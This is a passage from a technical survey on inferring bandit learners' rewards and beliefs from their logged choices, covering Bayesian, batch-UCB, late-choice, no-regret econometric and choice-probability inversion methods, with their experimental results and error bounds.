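| Switches from equal weights to θ halfway through | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
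| Moves steadily from equal weights to θ | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Reaches θ halfway through, then goes back | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian algorithm did best with agents that knew θ or learned by Bayes' rule, and the smooth algorithm did best with the rest. When an agent switched suddenly, the Bayesian algorithm was hardly better than guessing equal weights.

Fitting one fixed reward is the right approach for the agent that knew θ, yet this method surprisingly had twice the error of the Bayesian algorithm. The standard error was 0.24, nearly as large as the error itself, so one or two bad runs probably explain the result.

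For all seven agents, fitting a separate reward to each fifth of the history, to track how the agent changed, gave larger errors than fitting one reward to the whole history. Fitting a separate reward to every choice gave errors above 1.1. Both new algorithms avoid this problem by using neighbouring choices to estimate each belief.

The Bayesian algorithm also estimates the true θ. Its error was between 0.12 and 0.16 for the first five agents in the table, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 when assuming a fixed reward. For the last agent, which forgot what it had learned, the errors were 0.246 and 0.251, so modelling the learning did not really help. Jacq and colleagues' method did about as well as assuming a fixed reward. In a bandit, its assumption of soft policy improvement means only that the agent's choices become less random over time.

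The methods often reproduced the agents' choices about equally well. Hüyük and colleagues measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and actual choice probabilities. For the agent that learned as the Bayesian model assumes, the divergence was 0.024 for the Bayesian algorithm and 0.025 for the method that assumed a fixed reward, yet the fixed-reward method's error in beliefs was almost 50 per cent larger. Predicting an agent's choices well is therefore weak evidence that an observer has inferred the agent's beliefs correctly.

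### Tests with wrong assumptions

Most of the simulated agents already violated the Bayesian model in some way. In a further test, Hüyük and colleagues also made the agents' rewards depend on the squares of age, INR and weight difference, while the observer still used the plain values. One of the two new algorithms had the smallest error for every agent except the one that knew θ, for which assuming a fixed reward did best (0.125, against 0.188 for the Bayesian algorithm). But for the agent that moved steadily towards θ, the Bayesian algorithm's error was 0.378, higher than the 0.332 from guessing equal weights.

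They also tested the smooth algorithm on abrupt changes. In an invented history of 2,500 choices, clinicians first went by waiting time alone, then followed the MELD score exactly, then returned to waiting time. The algorithm found both changes, with an error of 0.308. A method that looks for break points and fits a separate reward to each piece did equally well with five pieces, with an error of 0.310. Fitting one fixed reward gave an error of 1.158.

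None of these tests covered an observer who misjudges how noisy the choices are. The agents allocating the 500 livers made softmax choices with λ = 0.05, and the Bayesian algorithm used the same value. An observer of real clinicians would have to guess λ. If the guess is wrong, or if clinicians become more consistent over the years, the inferred weights will all be too large or too small. The liver study partly avoids this by reporting each feature's share of the total, which doesn't change when all the weights change by the same factor.

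### A learner that updates in batches

Sampling thousands of possible histories is slow if the learner makes tens of thousands of choices. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method for learners that update only at the end of each batch of choices, such as a recommendation system that retrains once a day.

Let A_n be the sum of xxᵀ over all the options that the learner has chosen before batch n, and let V_n be A_n with a small constant added along the diagonal. The learner estimates θ from its past rewards by regularized least squares:

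θ_n = V_n⁻¹ × (sum of reward × features over all past choices)

Throughout batch n, the learner chooses the option with the highest UCB score, ⟨θ_n, x⟩ + α√(xᵀV_n⁻¹x), where α sets how much it explores. The observer can turn each choice into a condition on θ.

1. If the learner picks x over x′, then x has at least as high a score:

⟨θ_n, x − x′⟩ ≥ α [ √(x′ᵀV_n⁻¹x′) − √(xᵀV_n⁻¹x) ]

2. The observer can compute the right-hand side but not θ_n, which depends on the rewards. Replacing every past reward with its expected value ⟨θ, x⟩ turns θ_n into V_n⁻¹A_nθ.
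3. The condition is now linear in θ, and everything else in it is known to the observer. Among all the values of θ that satisfy every such condition, the observer takes the shortest.

The last step is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. With 20 batches of 1,000 choices among ten options, it has up to 180,000 conditions. Batching saves work because the observer needs to invert V_n only once per batch rather than after every choice.

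Suppose, for example, that a learner with α = 0.4 has pulled slot machine A 40 times and slot machine B 10 times, and that a batch is 50 pulls. Ignoring the small constant, the bonuses are 0.063 for A and 0.126 for B. The learner plays A for the whole of the next batch, so A pays at least 0.063 more than B. Those pulls lower A's bonus to 0.042. In the following batch the learner plays B, so A pays at most 0.084 more. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of limits, but the program returns the shortest θ that fits them, (0.032, −0.032), instead of searching for the moment when the learner switches. This θ has the smallest gap that the limits allow.

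The second step is an approximation. If the learner was unlucky with one feature in the first batch, it will avoid that feature throughout the second. The true θ will then violate many of the conditions, and there may be no θ that satisfies them all. Xu and colleagues let the software violate the conditions slightly, and allow violations ten times as large if it still doesn't find a solution. They give no bound on the error in θ.

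The same program can handle a learner that uses Thompson sampling. Such a learner has a random term that averages zero instead of the bonus, so the right-hand side of every condition becomes zero, and θ = 0 would satisfy them all. Xu and colleagues rule out this solution by replacing the right-hand side with a small constant, but they choose the constant themselves, so the length of θ is arbitrary.

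### Accuracy and running time

Xu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten features and on film recommendations with 50 features. The film data came from 943 MovieLens users and 1,682 films, and a model fitted to the real ratings supplied the feedback. In both tests, a UCB learner made 20 batches of 1,000 choices. The table shows how often the observer's estimate led to the same choice as the learner's final policy in new rounds, and how long the computation took.

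| | Quadratic program | One fixed reward | Hüyük and colleagues' Bayesian algorithm | Classifier that copies choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: agreement | 86% | 83% | 80% | 79% |
| Synthetic data: seconds | 7 | 37 | 86 | 117 |
| Synthetic data, first half only: agreement | 78% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Films: agreement | 88% | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Films: seconds | 15 | 44 | 147 | 163 |
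| Films, first half only: agreement | 82% | 78% | 33% | 70% |

The program's advantage was largest when the observer saw only the first half of the history, when the learner was still exploring. The program models the learner as favouring options the learner knows little about, so it doesn't attribute every such choice to a preference.

The comparison puts the Bayesian algorithm at a disadvantage. It was too slow to run on the full history, so Xu and colleagues gave it a random 1 per cent of the synthetic choices and 0.5 per cent of the film choices. The algorithm also assumes that the learner updates after every choice, which a batch learner doesn't do.

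The gains in reward were small. On the synthetic data, the program's estimate earned 0.598 per choice, compared with 0.588 for a fixed reward and 0.641 for the learner. On the film data, every method earned between 0.187 and 0.192, and the learner earned 0.193. When the film learner used Thompson sampling instead of UCB, the fixed-reward estimate agreed with the learner's final policy more often than the program's estimate did (87 per cent against 84).

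The observer has to know where the batches begin and end, which kind of algorithm the learner uses, and the features of every option since the first round to write down the conditions. The exploration parameter α matters less, because doubling it doubles the right-hand side of every condition and so doubles the estimated θ without changing its direction. The learner's true α was 0.4, but Xu and colleagues used 1 for the results above. When they tried values from 0.6 to 2, agreement with the final policy stayed within a percentage point on both data sets.

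The length of θ affects how well the learner's exploration can be reproduced. Xu and colleagues checked this by rerunning the learner with the estimated θ as the true reward and counting how many of its original choices it repeated. On the film data, it repeated 83 per cent when the observer assumed α = 0.6 and 89 per cent with α = 2, although 0.6 is much closer to the true value. This is probably because the program always picks the shortest θ that fits, which is too short, and an α that is too large compensates for it.

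## A contextual learner whose algorithm is unknown: using only its late choices

Xu and colleagues' method requires the observer to know what kind of algorithm the learner uses, and Hüyük and colleagues' first method assumes that the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kong and colleagues assume much less about the learner, which may explore in any way provided that it eventually picks the best option most of the time. The observer ignores the early choices and treats the late ones as if the learner knew θ and made occasional mistakes.

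The goal is low predictive regret, whether or not the observer's estimate θ̂ is close to θ. If x_best is the best option in a new round and x̂ is the one that θ̂ ranks highest, the predictive regret is

ρ = E[ ⟨θ, x_best⟩ − ⟨θ, x̂⟩ ]

where the average runs over new rounds.

### Fitting a rule to the end of the log

The log has N rounds, with K options in each.

1. The observer discards the first T rounds and keeps the remaining L = N − T.
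2. Every candidate θ̂ gives a rule, which is to pick the option with the highest ⟨θ̂, x⟩. The observer counts the kept rounds in which this rule disagrees with the learner.
3. It chooses the θ̂ with the fewest disagreements.

The third step is impractical with many features because the count changes in jumps, so small changes to θ̂ usually don't show which way to move it. In their experiments, Kong and colleagues therefore fitted the softmax model from McFadden's method, with a small penalty on the length of θ̂.

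### Why copying a fallible learner can work

The observer compares its rule with the learner's choices, but what matters is how the rule compares with the best choices. Kong and colleagues connect the two with an assumption about mistakes: after the first T rounds, the learner picks a wrong option with probability at most η(T), which is below one half, in every context. (Statisticians call this Massart noise.)

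To see why this helps, let p be the probability that the learner picks the best option in a given context, so p ≥ 1 − η.

1. A rule that picks the best option disagrees with the learner with probability 1 − p, which is at most η.
2. A rule that picks some other option agrees with the learner only when the learner makes that particular mistake. This happens with probability at most 1 − p, so the rule disagrees with probability at least p, which is at least 1 − η.
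3. The wrong rule therefore disagrees with the learner more often than the right one does, by at least (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η.

Averaging over contexts gives the lemma:

extra disagreement ≥ (1 − 2η) × share of contexts in which the rule is wrong

Here "extra" means compared with a rule that always picks the best option. Suppose η is 0.2 and the observer's rule disagrees with the learner 3 percentage points more often than the best rule would. Then the observer's rule is wrong in at most 0.03/0.6, or 5 per cent, of contexts.

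If the learner picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time in some context, the observer would imitate it best by copying the mistake. But with many options, the condition is stricter than necessary. A learner that picks the best of 200 options 30 per cent of the time and each of the others less than 1 per cent violates it badly, yet the best option is still easy to identify. The proof works as long as the learner picks the best option more often than any other by a clear margin.

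### How much to discard

The observer sees only L choices, so the rule with the fewest disagreements in the log may not be the one with the fewest in the long run. Kong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of disagreements is close to the long-run share for all θ̂ at once. The chosen rule's extra disagreement is then at most twice the largest discrepancy, and the lemma turns this into a bound on how often the rule is wrong. If θ and the features have length at most 1, a wrong choice costs at most 2, so

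ρ ≤ C/(1 − 2η(T)) × √( (d log K · log L + log(1/δ)) / L )

for some constant C. Discarding more rounds makes the first factor smaller, because the learner errs less often later on, but it also leaves fewer choices to learn from.

To bound η(T), Kong and colleagues assume that the best option in every context beats all the others by at least Δmin, and that the learner's regret after T rounds is at most c√T. Every mistake adds at least Δmin to the regret, so the learner makes at most c√T/Δmin mistakes on average, or c/(Δmin√T) per round. They also assume that the error rate never rises, so the rate at round T can't exceed this per-round average.

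With c = 2, Δmin = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the bound on η(T) is 20/√T, which drops below one half after 1,600 rounds. The last column below shows the part of the bound that depends on T, leaving out the logarithm of L.

| Rounds discarded | η(T) at most | 1/(1 − 2η) | 1/(1 − 2η) divided by √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 0.058 |
| 3,981 | 0.32 | 2.7 | 0.035 |
| 5,500 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
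| 8,000 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 0.040 |
| 9,500 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 0.076 |

In this example, the observer can discard anything from 40 to 80 per cent of the log without much harm. That is fortunate, because an observer who doesn't know c or Δmin can't calculate the best cut-off.

Kong and colleagues suggest discarding the first N^0.9 rounds, which is 3,981 out of 10,000. The discarded share falls slowly as N grows, to 25 per cent at a million rounds. With any exponent strictly between 0 and 1, the number of discarded rounds T grows with N, so η(T) goes to zero, but T eventually becomes a negligible share of N. Predictive regret then shrinks as √(d log K/N), apart from logarithmic factors. Kong and colleagues point out that a standard learner's average regret also shrinks as 1/√N, although the learner sees its rewards and the observer doesn't.

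That comparison makes the observer look slightly better than it should. A learner's average regret includes regret from its early exploration, so its final policy usually has lower regret than that average.

### From average regret to errors in every context

The lemma requires a limit on the learner's mistakes in each context. A regret bound limits only their total, so the argument can fail in two ways.

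The learner may make its mistakes late. With c = 2 and Δmin = 0.1, a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds allows 2,000 mistakes, all of which could fall in the last 2,000 rounds without violating the regret bound. Kong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the error rate never rises. Real algorithms needn't save their mistakes for the end, but they may never stop making them. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this for standard UCB learners with fixed arms.

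The learner's mistakes may also be concentrated in particular contexts. Suppose a clinician always chooses wrongly for a rare condition that 5 per cent of patients have, and correctly for everyone else. The average error rate is only 5 per cent, but the observer will learn to repeat the mistake for patients with that condition. A clinician with low regret must eventually correct this mistake, because making it in 5 per cent of rounds would add too much regret. But if contexts vary continuously, there can always be some smaller group that the clinician still gets wrong. So the bound on average regret doesn't imply the condition that the lemma needs.

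The final result still holds and has a simpler proof. The observer's rule can be wrong in a context only if it disagrees with the learner or the learner is wrong too. Let e be the learner's average error rate over the kept rounds, and let ε_L be the largest discrepancy between observed and long-run disagreement.

1. The best rule disagrees with the learner at rate e.
2. The observer's rule has the fewest disagreements in the log, so its long-run rate of disagreement is at most e + 2ε_L.
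3. The observer's rule is therefore wrong in at most (e + 2ε_L) + e = 2e + 2ε_L of contexts.

This needs no limit on errors in any particular context, and the errors can happen at any time. Since e is at most c√N/(Δmin L), both terms shrink as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, even if the observer keeps the whole log.

So the observer doesn't need to discard the early rounds to get the rate, but doing so can still help a lot in a log of ordinary length. In the example with 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, 2e is 40 per cent if the observer keeps every round. If most of those mistakes came early, discarding the early rounds would reduce 2e sharply.

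### A minimum gap hides the direction of θ

The minimum gap makes it easier to find a good policy but impossible to find θ. Let θ′ be any parameter closer to θ than Δmin/2. In any context, compare the best option x_best with another option x:

⟨θ′, x_best − x⟩ = ⟨θ, x_best − x⟩ + ⟨θ′ − θ, x_best − x⟩

The first term on the right is at least Δmin. Features have length at most 1, so x_best and x are at most 2 apart. The second term is therefore at least −2‖θ′ − θ‖, which is greater than −Δmin. The sum is positive, so x_best is also the best option under θ′.

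Every parameter within Δmin/2 of θ therefore leads to the same optimal choices in every context that can arise. If θ has length 1 and Δmin is 0.2, these parameters include some that point 5 degrees away from θ. So the cone of compatible parameters from the fruit example never narrows to a single direction, however long the log is.

No method that relies only on Kong and colleagues' assumptions and the learner's late choices can distinguish θ from θ′. A learner could make different mistakes under the two parameters, but the assumptions also allow a learner that makes no late mistakes, and its late choices would be identical under both.

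Kong and colleagues prove only that the observer finds a good policy. In their conclusion, they write that the learner's utility function is "entirely recoverable from interaction traces", but this is false under the conditions of their corollary.

### Tests with 50 features and 200 options

Kong and colleagues also measured the error in direction, which is the distance between θ̂ and θ after scaling both to length 1. They simulated two learners, one using linear UCB and the other linear Thompson sampling, which chose among 200 options with 50 features each for 10,000 rounds. They drew the features from a bell curve and scaled each feature vector to length at most 1. They drew θ at random from the vectors of length 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards.

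Predictive regret and the error in direction were high when the observer kept the whole log, lowest at an intermediate cut-off, and high again when it kept too little. The pattern was similar with 20 features and with 50 or 100 options.

Another comparison tracked the error in direction as the log grew, for three observers and the learner itself:

| Observer | Rounds discarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
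| Keeps everything | 0 | Consistently worse than the learner |
| Follows the rule | N^0.9 | Unreliable on short logs, then much better than keeping everything |
| "Best achieved" | Whichever number gives the smallest error | About as good as the learner, or slightly better |

For the "best achieved" curve, Kong and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and reported the smallest error. They needed the true θ to do this, and an observer doesn't have it. The smallest of many noisy errors also tends to be lower than the error the same cut-off would give on a fresh log. The curve is a useful limit on what a better cut-off rule could achieve, but it is poor evidence that an observer can match the learner. The N^0.9 rule is the fairer test, and its error approached the "best achieved" curve as the log grew.

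The theory doesn't rule out keeping every choice, so it is slightly puzzling that doing so worked so badly. The softmax fit may be the cause. The theorem is about the rule with the fewest disagreements, and such a rule can ignore a minority of odd choices. A softmax fit penalizes confident wrong predictions, so a batch of exploratory choices can shift θ̂ substantially. Kong and colleagues note that a good softmax fit also leads to few disagreements, but in general that requires a more flexible model than a linear one.

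### What the simulated contexts change

The simulated contexts have no minimum gap between the best and second-best options. If the features have length 1, the best of the 200 options beats the second-best by about 0.04 on average, but in about 2 per cent of rounds the gap is below 0.001. When two options are that close, even a well-trained learner picks the wrong one nearly half the time, and when three are that close, it may be wrong more often than right. The corollary therefore doesn't apply to the experiments. For the same reason, the argument that the direction of θ can't be recovered doesn't apply either, and a long enough log can be used to recover it.

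The general bound is also too loose to explain the results. With C = 1, no mistakes by the learner and 6,019 rounds left, it is at least 0.62, while an observer who picked options at random would lose only about 0.38 per round.

In these contexts there is an exact relation between the two measures. The features point in all directions equally, so if θ̂ is at an angle φ to θ, the option it ranks highest is worth cos φ times as much, on average, as the best option. With an error in direction of E, this means that

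ρ = 0.38 × E²/2

The plots for 50 features cover errors from roughly 0.3 upwards. An error of 0.3 is an angle of 17 degrees. The observer can still choose well with an estimate of θ this rough, losing only 0.017 per round, or 4.5 per cent of what the best option is worth.

The relation also works in reverse, because in these contexts an observer with small predictive regret must have nearly the right direction. Using this fact requires a bound on predictive regret that doesn't depend on a minimum gap. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* supplies one for an observer that updates its estimate after every choice and discards none. The observer runs about log N copies of an update rule with different step sizes and combines their estimates, so it doesn't need to know beforehand how many mistakes the agent will make. The bound has the same form as CoRectron's. If the gaps of the agent's choices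 add up to D, the observer loses at most on the order of d log N + √(D d log N) more than the agent.

For a learner, D is its regret. If D is on the order of √N, the observer's total regret exceeds the learner's by only about N^(1/4), ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The observer's average regret is then on the order of 1/√N, the rate in Kong and colleagues' corollary. If new contexts resemble old ones, an observer who keeps one of its N estimates at random has this predictive regret on average. By the relation above, its error in direction typically shrinks as N^(−1/4) or faster. This guarantee about direction applies to contexts like the simulated ones and requires neither a minimum gap nor a cut-off.

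### Checking the assumption without seeing rewards

An observer of a real log doesn't know which options are best, so can't check how often the learner is wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the learner becomes more predictable. They divided each simulated log into equal stretches of time, fitted a softmax rule to 80 per cent of the choices in each stretch, and used it to predict the rest. Over 20 runs, prediction accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher in the last 30 per cent of the stretches than in the first.

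They also fitted a rule to the last 30 per cent of each log and compared it with the learner's choices throughout. The rule's rate of agreement with the learner was 21 percentage points higher for late choices than for early ones.

These checks can show that a learner hasn't settled, but not whether it has settled on the right answer. Clinicians who gradually came to share a false belief, or who started following a mistaken guideline, would also become more predictable. The observer would then recover that belief or guideline very accurately.

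### Why the early rounds matter less when the options change

The methods of Guo and colleagues and Guha and colleagues infer rewards from how the learner explores, so they would fail if the exploration were discarded. With fixed arms, a learner's late choices are nearly all the same and provide little information about the gaps between the arms' rewards.

When the options change, the learner's late choices keep giving the observer new information about the reward parameters, even if the learner has stopped exploring. In the same way, each new offer of fruit narrowed the range of possible exchange rates between apples and pears.

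As in the fruit example, the late choices reveal only the direction of the reward parameters. An exploring UCB learner's choices also reveal their scale, because the learner adds a bonus in units of reward to each option's estimated reward, and an observer who knows the bonus can compare the two. The observer loses that evidence by discarding the early rounds, but couldn't have interpreted it without knowing the algorithm.

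The length of the θ̂ that the softmax fit returns mostly reflects how consistent the late choices are and how strongly the fit penalizes long θ̂, so it isn't a measure of the size of the rewards.

### Inferring advertisers' values from low regret alone

Economists had already tried assuming only that a learner has low regret. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studied advertisers who bid for places next to search results. Earlier methods assumed that the bids were in equilibrium, with each advertiser responding optimally to the others. That assumption is doubtful in a market where new campaigns start every day and software changes the bids several times an hour.

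An advertiser pays only when someone clicks on its ad. If a click is worth θ to the advertiser, its reward is

θ × clicks − cost

The observer knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, so it can work out how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost. Suppose the advertiser's regret is at most ε, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned it more than ε extra per day. Then for every alternative bid

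θ × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + ε

For example, an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $60. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $90, and a lower one 80 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most $30, so θ is at most $1.50. The lower bid would have saved $20 but lost 20 clicks, so those clicks were worth at least $20 and θ is at least $1. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $4 a day, the range widens to $0.80 to $1.70.

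The answer is therefore a set of pairs, each a value and a regret level that together could explain the bids. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that this set is convex and easy to compute. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly as N^(−1/3) under mild conditions, only a logarithmic factor slower than with a method that assumes equilibrium.

The range is in dollars, so the observer recovers the scale too. This is possible because the observer already knows the weight of the reward's second part, the cost.

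Sometimes no value of θ fits with zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $80 and the lower one only $36, θ would have to be both at most $1 and at least $1.20. Allowing regret of $2 a day leaves exactly one value, $1.10. Nekipelov and colleagues get a single estimate in a similar way, but they minimize regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

They applied it to nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing, all from one industry, who changed their bids frequently. Over one week, about 30 per cent of an advertiser's listings typically fitted some value with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. By these estimates, advertisers bid on average about 60 per cent of what a click was worth to them. Nobody knew the advertisers' actual values, so nobody could check the estimates.

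Choosing the value with the least regret assumes that the advertiser learned as well as the data allow. In the last example, an advertiser whose actual regret was $10 a day could value a click at anything from $0.70 to $1.50, and the estimate would still be $1.10. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the minimum-regret estimate to bidders in an experiment. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a later variant that treats lower-regret values as more likely instead of ruling out all but one. On data from experiments with people, this variant predicted better than classical economic models.

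An observer of a contextual learner could report a set in the same way. For each θ of length 1, it would calculate how much reward per round the learner lost compared with choosing the best options under that θ, and keep every θ for which the loss is at most ε. With ε = 0, this is the cone of compatible parameters. A larger ε allows for mistakes, but the observer has to decide how much regret is plausible. If the contexts had a minimum gap, the set would include all the directions that no log can distinguish, whereas Kong and colleagues' method returns one of them with no sign that the others fit equally well.

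## Recovering what a learner believes about the arms, not what they pay

Kong and colleagues discard a learner's early choices because its mistakes obscure θ. But those mistakes are good evidence of what the learner believed when it made them. Petriconi and colleagues try to recover these beliefs for a learner that picks randomly among fixed arms, with probabilities that change as it learns.

A machine's true average payout affects a learner's choices only through the rewards the learner has received. Suppose two players use the same algorithm and have received the same rewards so far, but one player's favourite machine pays 0.5 on average and the other's pays 0.8. Both players choose their next machine with the same probabilities because their estimates are the same.

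The estimates also tend to be too low, because a learner often stops pulling an arm just after a run of bad luck. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves this for many standard bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for UCB-style learners. When rewards have standard deviation 1, the paper's formula implies that the average for a worse arm is too low by about 0.23 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and 0.16 after 100 million.

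An observer who wants the true payouts also faces the lower bound that Guo and colleagues proved, but one who wants only the learner's estimates does not.

### Choice probabilities with a known form

Low regret alone may reveal only the best arm, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, so Petriconi and colleagues assume a form for the learner's choice probabilities. Let μ_a be the learner's estimate of what arm a pays on average, and let s_a be the standard deviation of its belief about that average. The learner pulls arm a with probability

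q_a = v( (μ_a − τ) / s_a )

Here v is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If v is the normal distribution function Φ, then q_a is the probability, under the learner's belief, that arm a's reward exceeds τ. Thompson sampling instead uses the probability that arm a's reward exceeds that of every other arm. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Φ version as a fast approximation to Thompson sampling's probabilities, with τ standing in for the unknown reward of the best arm.

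Another version comes from O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*. For bell-curve beliefs, their learner chooses the probabilities that maximize

Σ over arms a of q_a × [ μ_a + s_a √(2 log(1/q_a)) ]

This adds a bonus to each estimate, as UCB does, but the bonus is larger for arms the learner is less likely to pull. Menet and colleagues show that the solution has the form above, with a different function Ψ in place of Φ. O'Donoghue and Lattimore prove that their learner's regret, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. No such guarantee is known for the Φ version.

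### From probabilities to gaps

Suppose that the observer knows the learner's probabilities in some round.

1. Applying the inverse of v to each probability gives z_a = (μ_a − τ)/s_a.
2. Multiplying by s_a gives μ_a − τ = s_a z_a.
3. Subtracting one arm's result from another's removes τ, which the observer doesn't know:

μ_A − μ_B = s_A z_A − s_B z_B

As before, the observer can calculate the uncertainties by counting pulls. If the learner's beliefs about the arms are independent, with prior variance s₀² and reward noise of variance σ², then after n pulls of an arm

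1/s_a² = 1/s₀² + n/σ²

For example, let both variances be 1, and suppose the learner has pulled machine A 10 times and machine B 3 times. The uncertainties are then 0.3 and 0.5. If the learner now pulls A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and v is Φ, then z is 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B. The learner's estimate is 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.25 above the threshold for A and 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 below it for B, so the learner believes that A pays about 0.67 more than B.

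This takes far less computation than Hüyük and colleagues' method, which samples thousands of possible histories. But the observer must know the agent's choice probabilities, not only its choices as in their method.

The believed gap is also some evidence about the true one. If the learner's prior describes the machines reasonably well, the observer can adopt the learner's belief. The true gap is then 0.67, give or take 0.58 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.5²), so the payouts would remain very uncertain even if the observer knew this learner's estimates exactly.

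### What the observer has to know

Petriconi and colleagues describe their observer as not knowing exactly which algorithm the learner uses. Their procedure still requires four inputs: the function v, the variances and correlations in the learner's prior, the variance of the reward noise, and good estimates of the choice probabilities. It doesn't require the prior means, since μ_a already includes their influence.

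The function matters a good deal. In the example, Ψ would give a gap of 0.87 instead of 0.67.

A mistake about the prior usually does less harm, because the term n/σ² soon outweighs 1/s₀². Petriconi and colleagues tested observers whose prior variance for one arm ranged from a quarter to four times the true value. The errors were largest early on and generally shrank with more pulls. They were worst when the mistake was about the best arm, because the method measures every gap from that arm.

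Observing more pulls doesn't correct a mistake about the noise. If the observer's σ is twice the true value, the inferred gaps end up about twice as large as they should be after many pulls. If its s₀ is also twice the true value, every inferred gap is exactly doubled from the start, and the observer can't detect the mistake from the choices.

### Stable estimates or many rounds

When the learner almost always chooses the same arm, small differences in choice probability correspond to large differences in belief. In the example, the inferred gap is 1.86 if the learner pulls A with probability 0.99 and 2.47 if the probability is 0.999. Raising the probability by the same 0.009 from 0.8 would widen the gap by only 0.03.

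An observer who estimates the probabilities by counting will struggle to tell 0.99 from 0.999. In 1,000 pulls at fixed probabilities, the learner would pull B about ten times at 0.99 and about once at 0.999. At 0.999 there is also a 37 per cent chance that it never pulls B, which would make the inferred gap infinite.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore measure errors only in usable rounds. The reference is the arm pulled most often over the whole run. A round is usable if the learner pulls a different arm and that arm and the reference each had a probability of at least b. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs b in the example.

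| Cut-off b | Largest gap in a usable round | Possible error in the gap if each probability is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.03 |

A high cut-off gives stable estimates but leaves only a few rounds, in which the learner is close to undecided. Lowering it adds rounds with larger gaps but makes the estimates much more sensitive to errors in the probabilities.

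### Error bounds

Let η be the largest error in any of the observer's probability estimates, and let S be the steepest slope of the inverse of v between b − 2η and 1 − b + 2η. The cut-off must be above 2η. In a usable round, the error in the inferred gap between arm a and the reference arm is at most

(s_a + s_ref) × S × η

With Φ, a cut-off of 0.2 and η = 0.02, S is 4.1. The error in the example is then at most 0.07, about a tenth of the gap.

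For a whole run, Petriconi and colleagues add up the errors in usable rounds and divide by the total number of rounds, T. The result, W, is the share of rounds that are usable times the average error in those rounds. If the prior variances are at most 1, then

W ≤ S η × [ ((1 + √2 σ)√G + 2σ)/√T + (m + 1)/T ]

Here G measures how much T pulls could reveal about the payouts, and it grows only as log T for a fixed number of arms. The number of rounds in which the learner didn't pull the reference arm is m. If there is a single best arm, m/T shrinks towards zero for a low-regret learner, so W shrinks too, even if η never improves.

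This is less impressive than it sounds, since W falls partly because it is divided by T. If 200 rounds out of 10,000 are usable and the observer is wrong by 0.5 in every one of them, W is only 0.01. W would approach zero as the learner settled even if the observer always estimated the gap as zero. The average error in usable rounds is a better measure of how well the inversion works, and Petriconi and colleagues also report it.

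### Estimating the probabilities in batches

If the learner updates its beliefs only after every n pulls, its probabilities stay fixed within each batch and the observer can estimate them from the frequencies. With K arms and B batches, all the estimates are within

η = √( log(2KB/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ. For four arms, 20,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, η is 0.09 with batches of 500 and 0.04 with batches of 2,000. The cut-off must be twice as large, so it has to exceed 0.19 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

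Larger batches also slow the learner down. In the bound for batches, √n replaces the 1 in front of √2 σ, which cancels the improvement in η. Their remaining advantage is that a smaller η keeps S low.

For a learner that updates after every pull, Petriconi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from its last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, but the method has no guarantee because the probabilities change over those choices.

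### Thompson sampling and other learners

Thompson sampling doesn't belong to the family, and it never computes its choice probabilities. Petriconi and colleagues extend their bound to such learners by comparing each one with a member of the family that has seen the same rewards. They replace η with ε, the largest difference between the two learners' choice probabilities, and add the largest difference between their believed gaps to the bound. For Thompson sampling this second difference is zero, because both learners update the same bell curves by Bayes' rule.

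The first difference can be substantial. Menet and colleagues measured how much probability the approximations put on the wrong arms. For randomly generated independent beliefs, the average was 5 per cent with Φ and 10 per cent with Ψ. For a set of correlated arms, it was 14 per cent with Φ and 37 per cent with Ψ.

With two arms and independent beliefs, a Thompson learner pulls A with probability

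Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, use a version of this formula to model how people explore. If the learner in the example is a Thompson sampler, a probability of 0.8 means it believes the gap is 0.49. Inverting with Φ overestimates that gap by 37 per cent, and with Ψ by 77 per cent.

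An observer who knows that the learner uses Thompson sampling can apply the exact formula instead. With more arms there is no formula this simple, but economists have solved an equivalent problem called demand inversion. They observe each product's market share, assume a distribution for the random part of shoppers' tastes, and work out how much shoppers like each product on average. *A General Method for Demand Inversion* (2018) turns this into a convex optimization problem, and *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) traces the theorem behind it to the 1970s.

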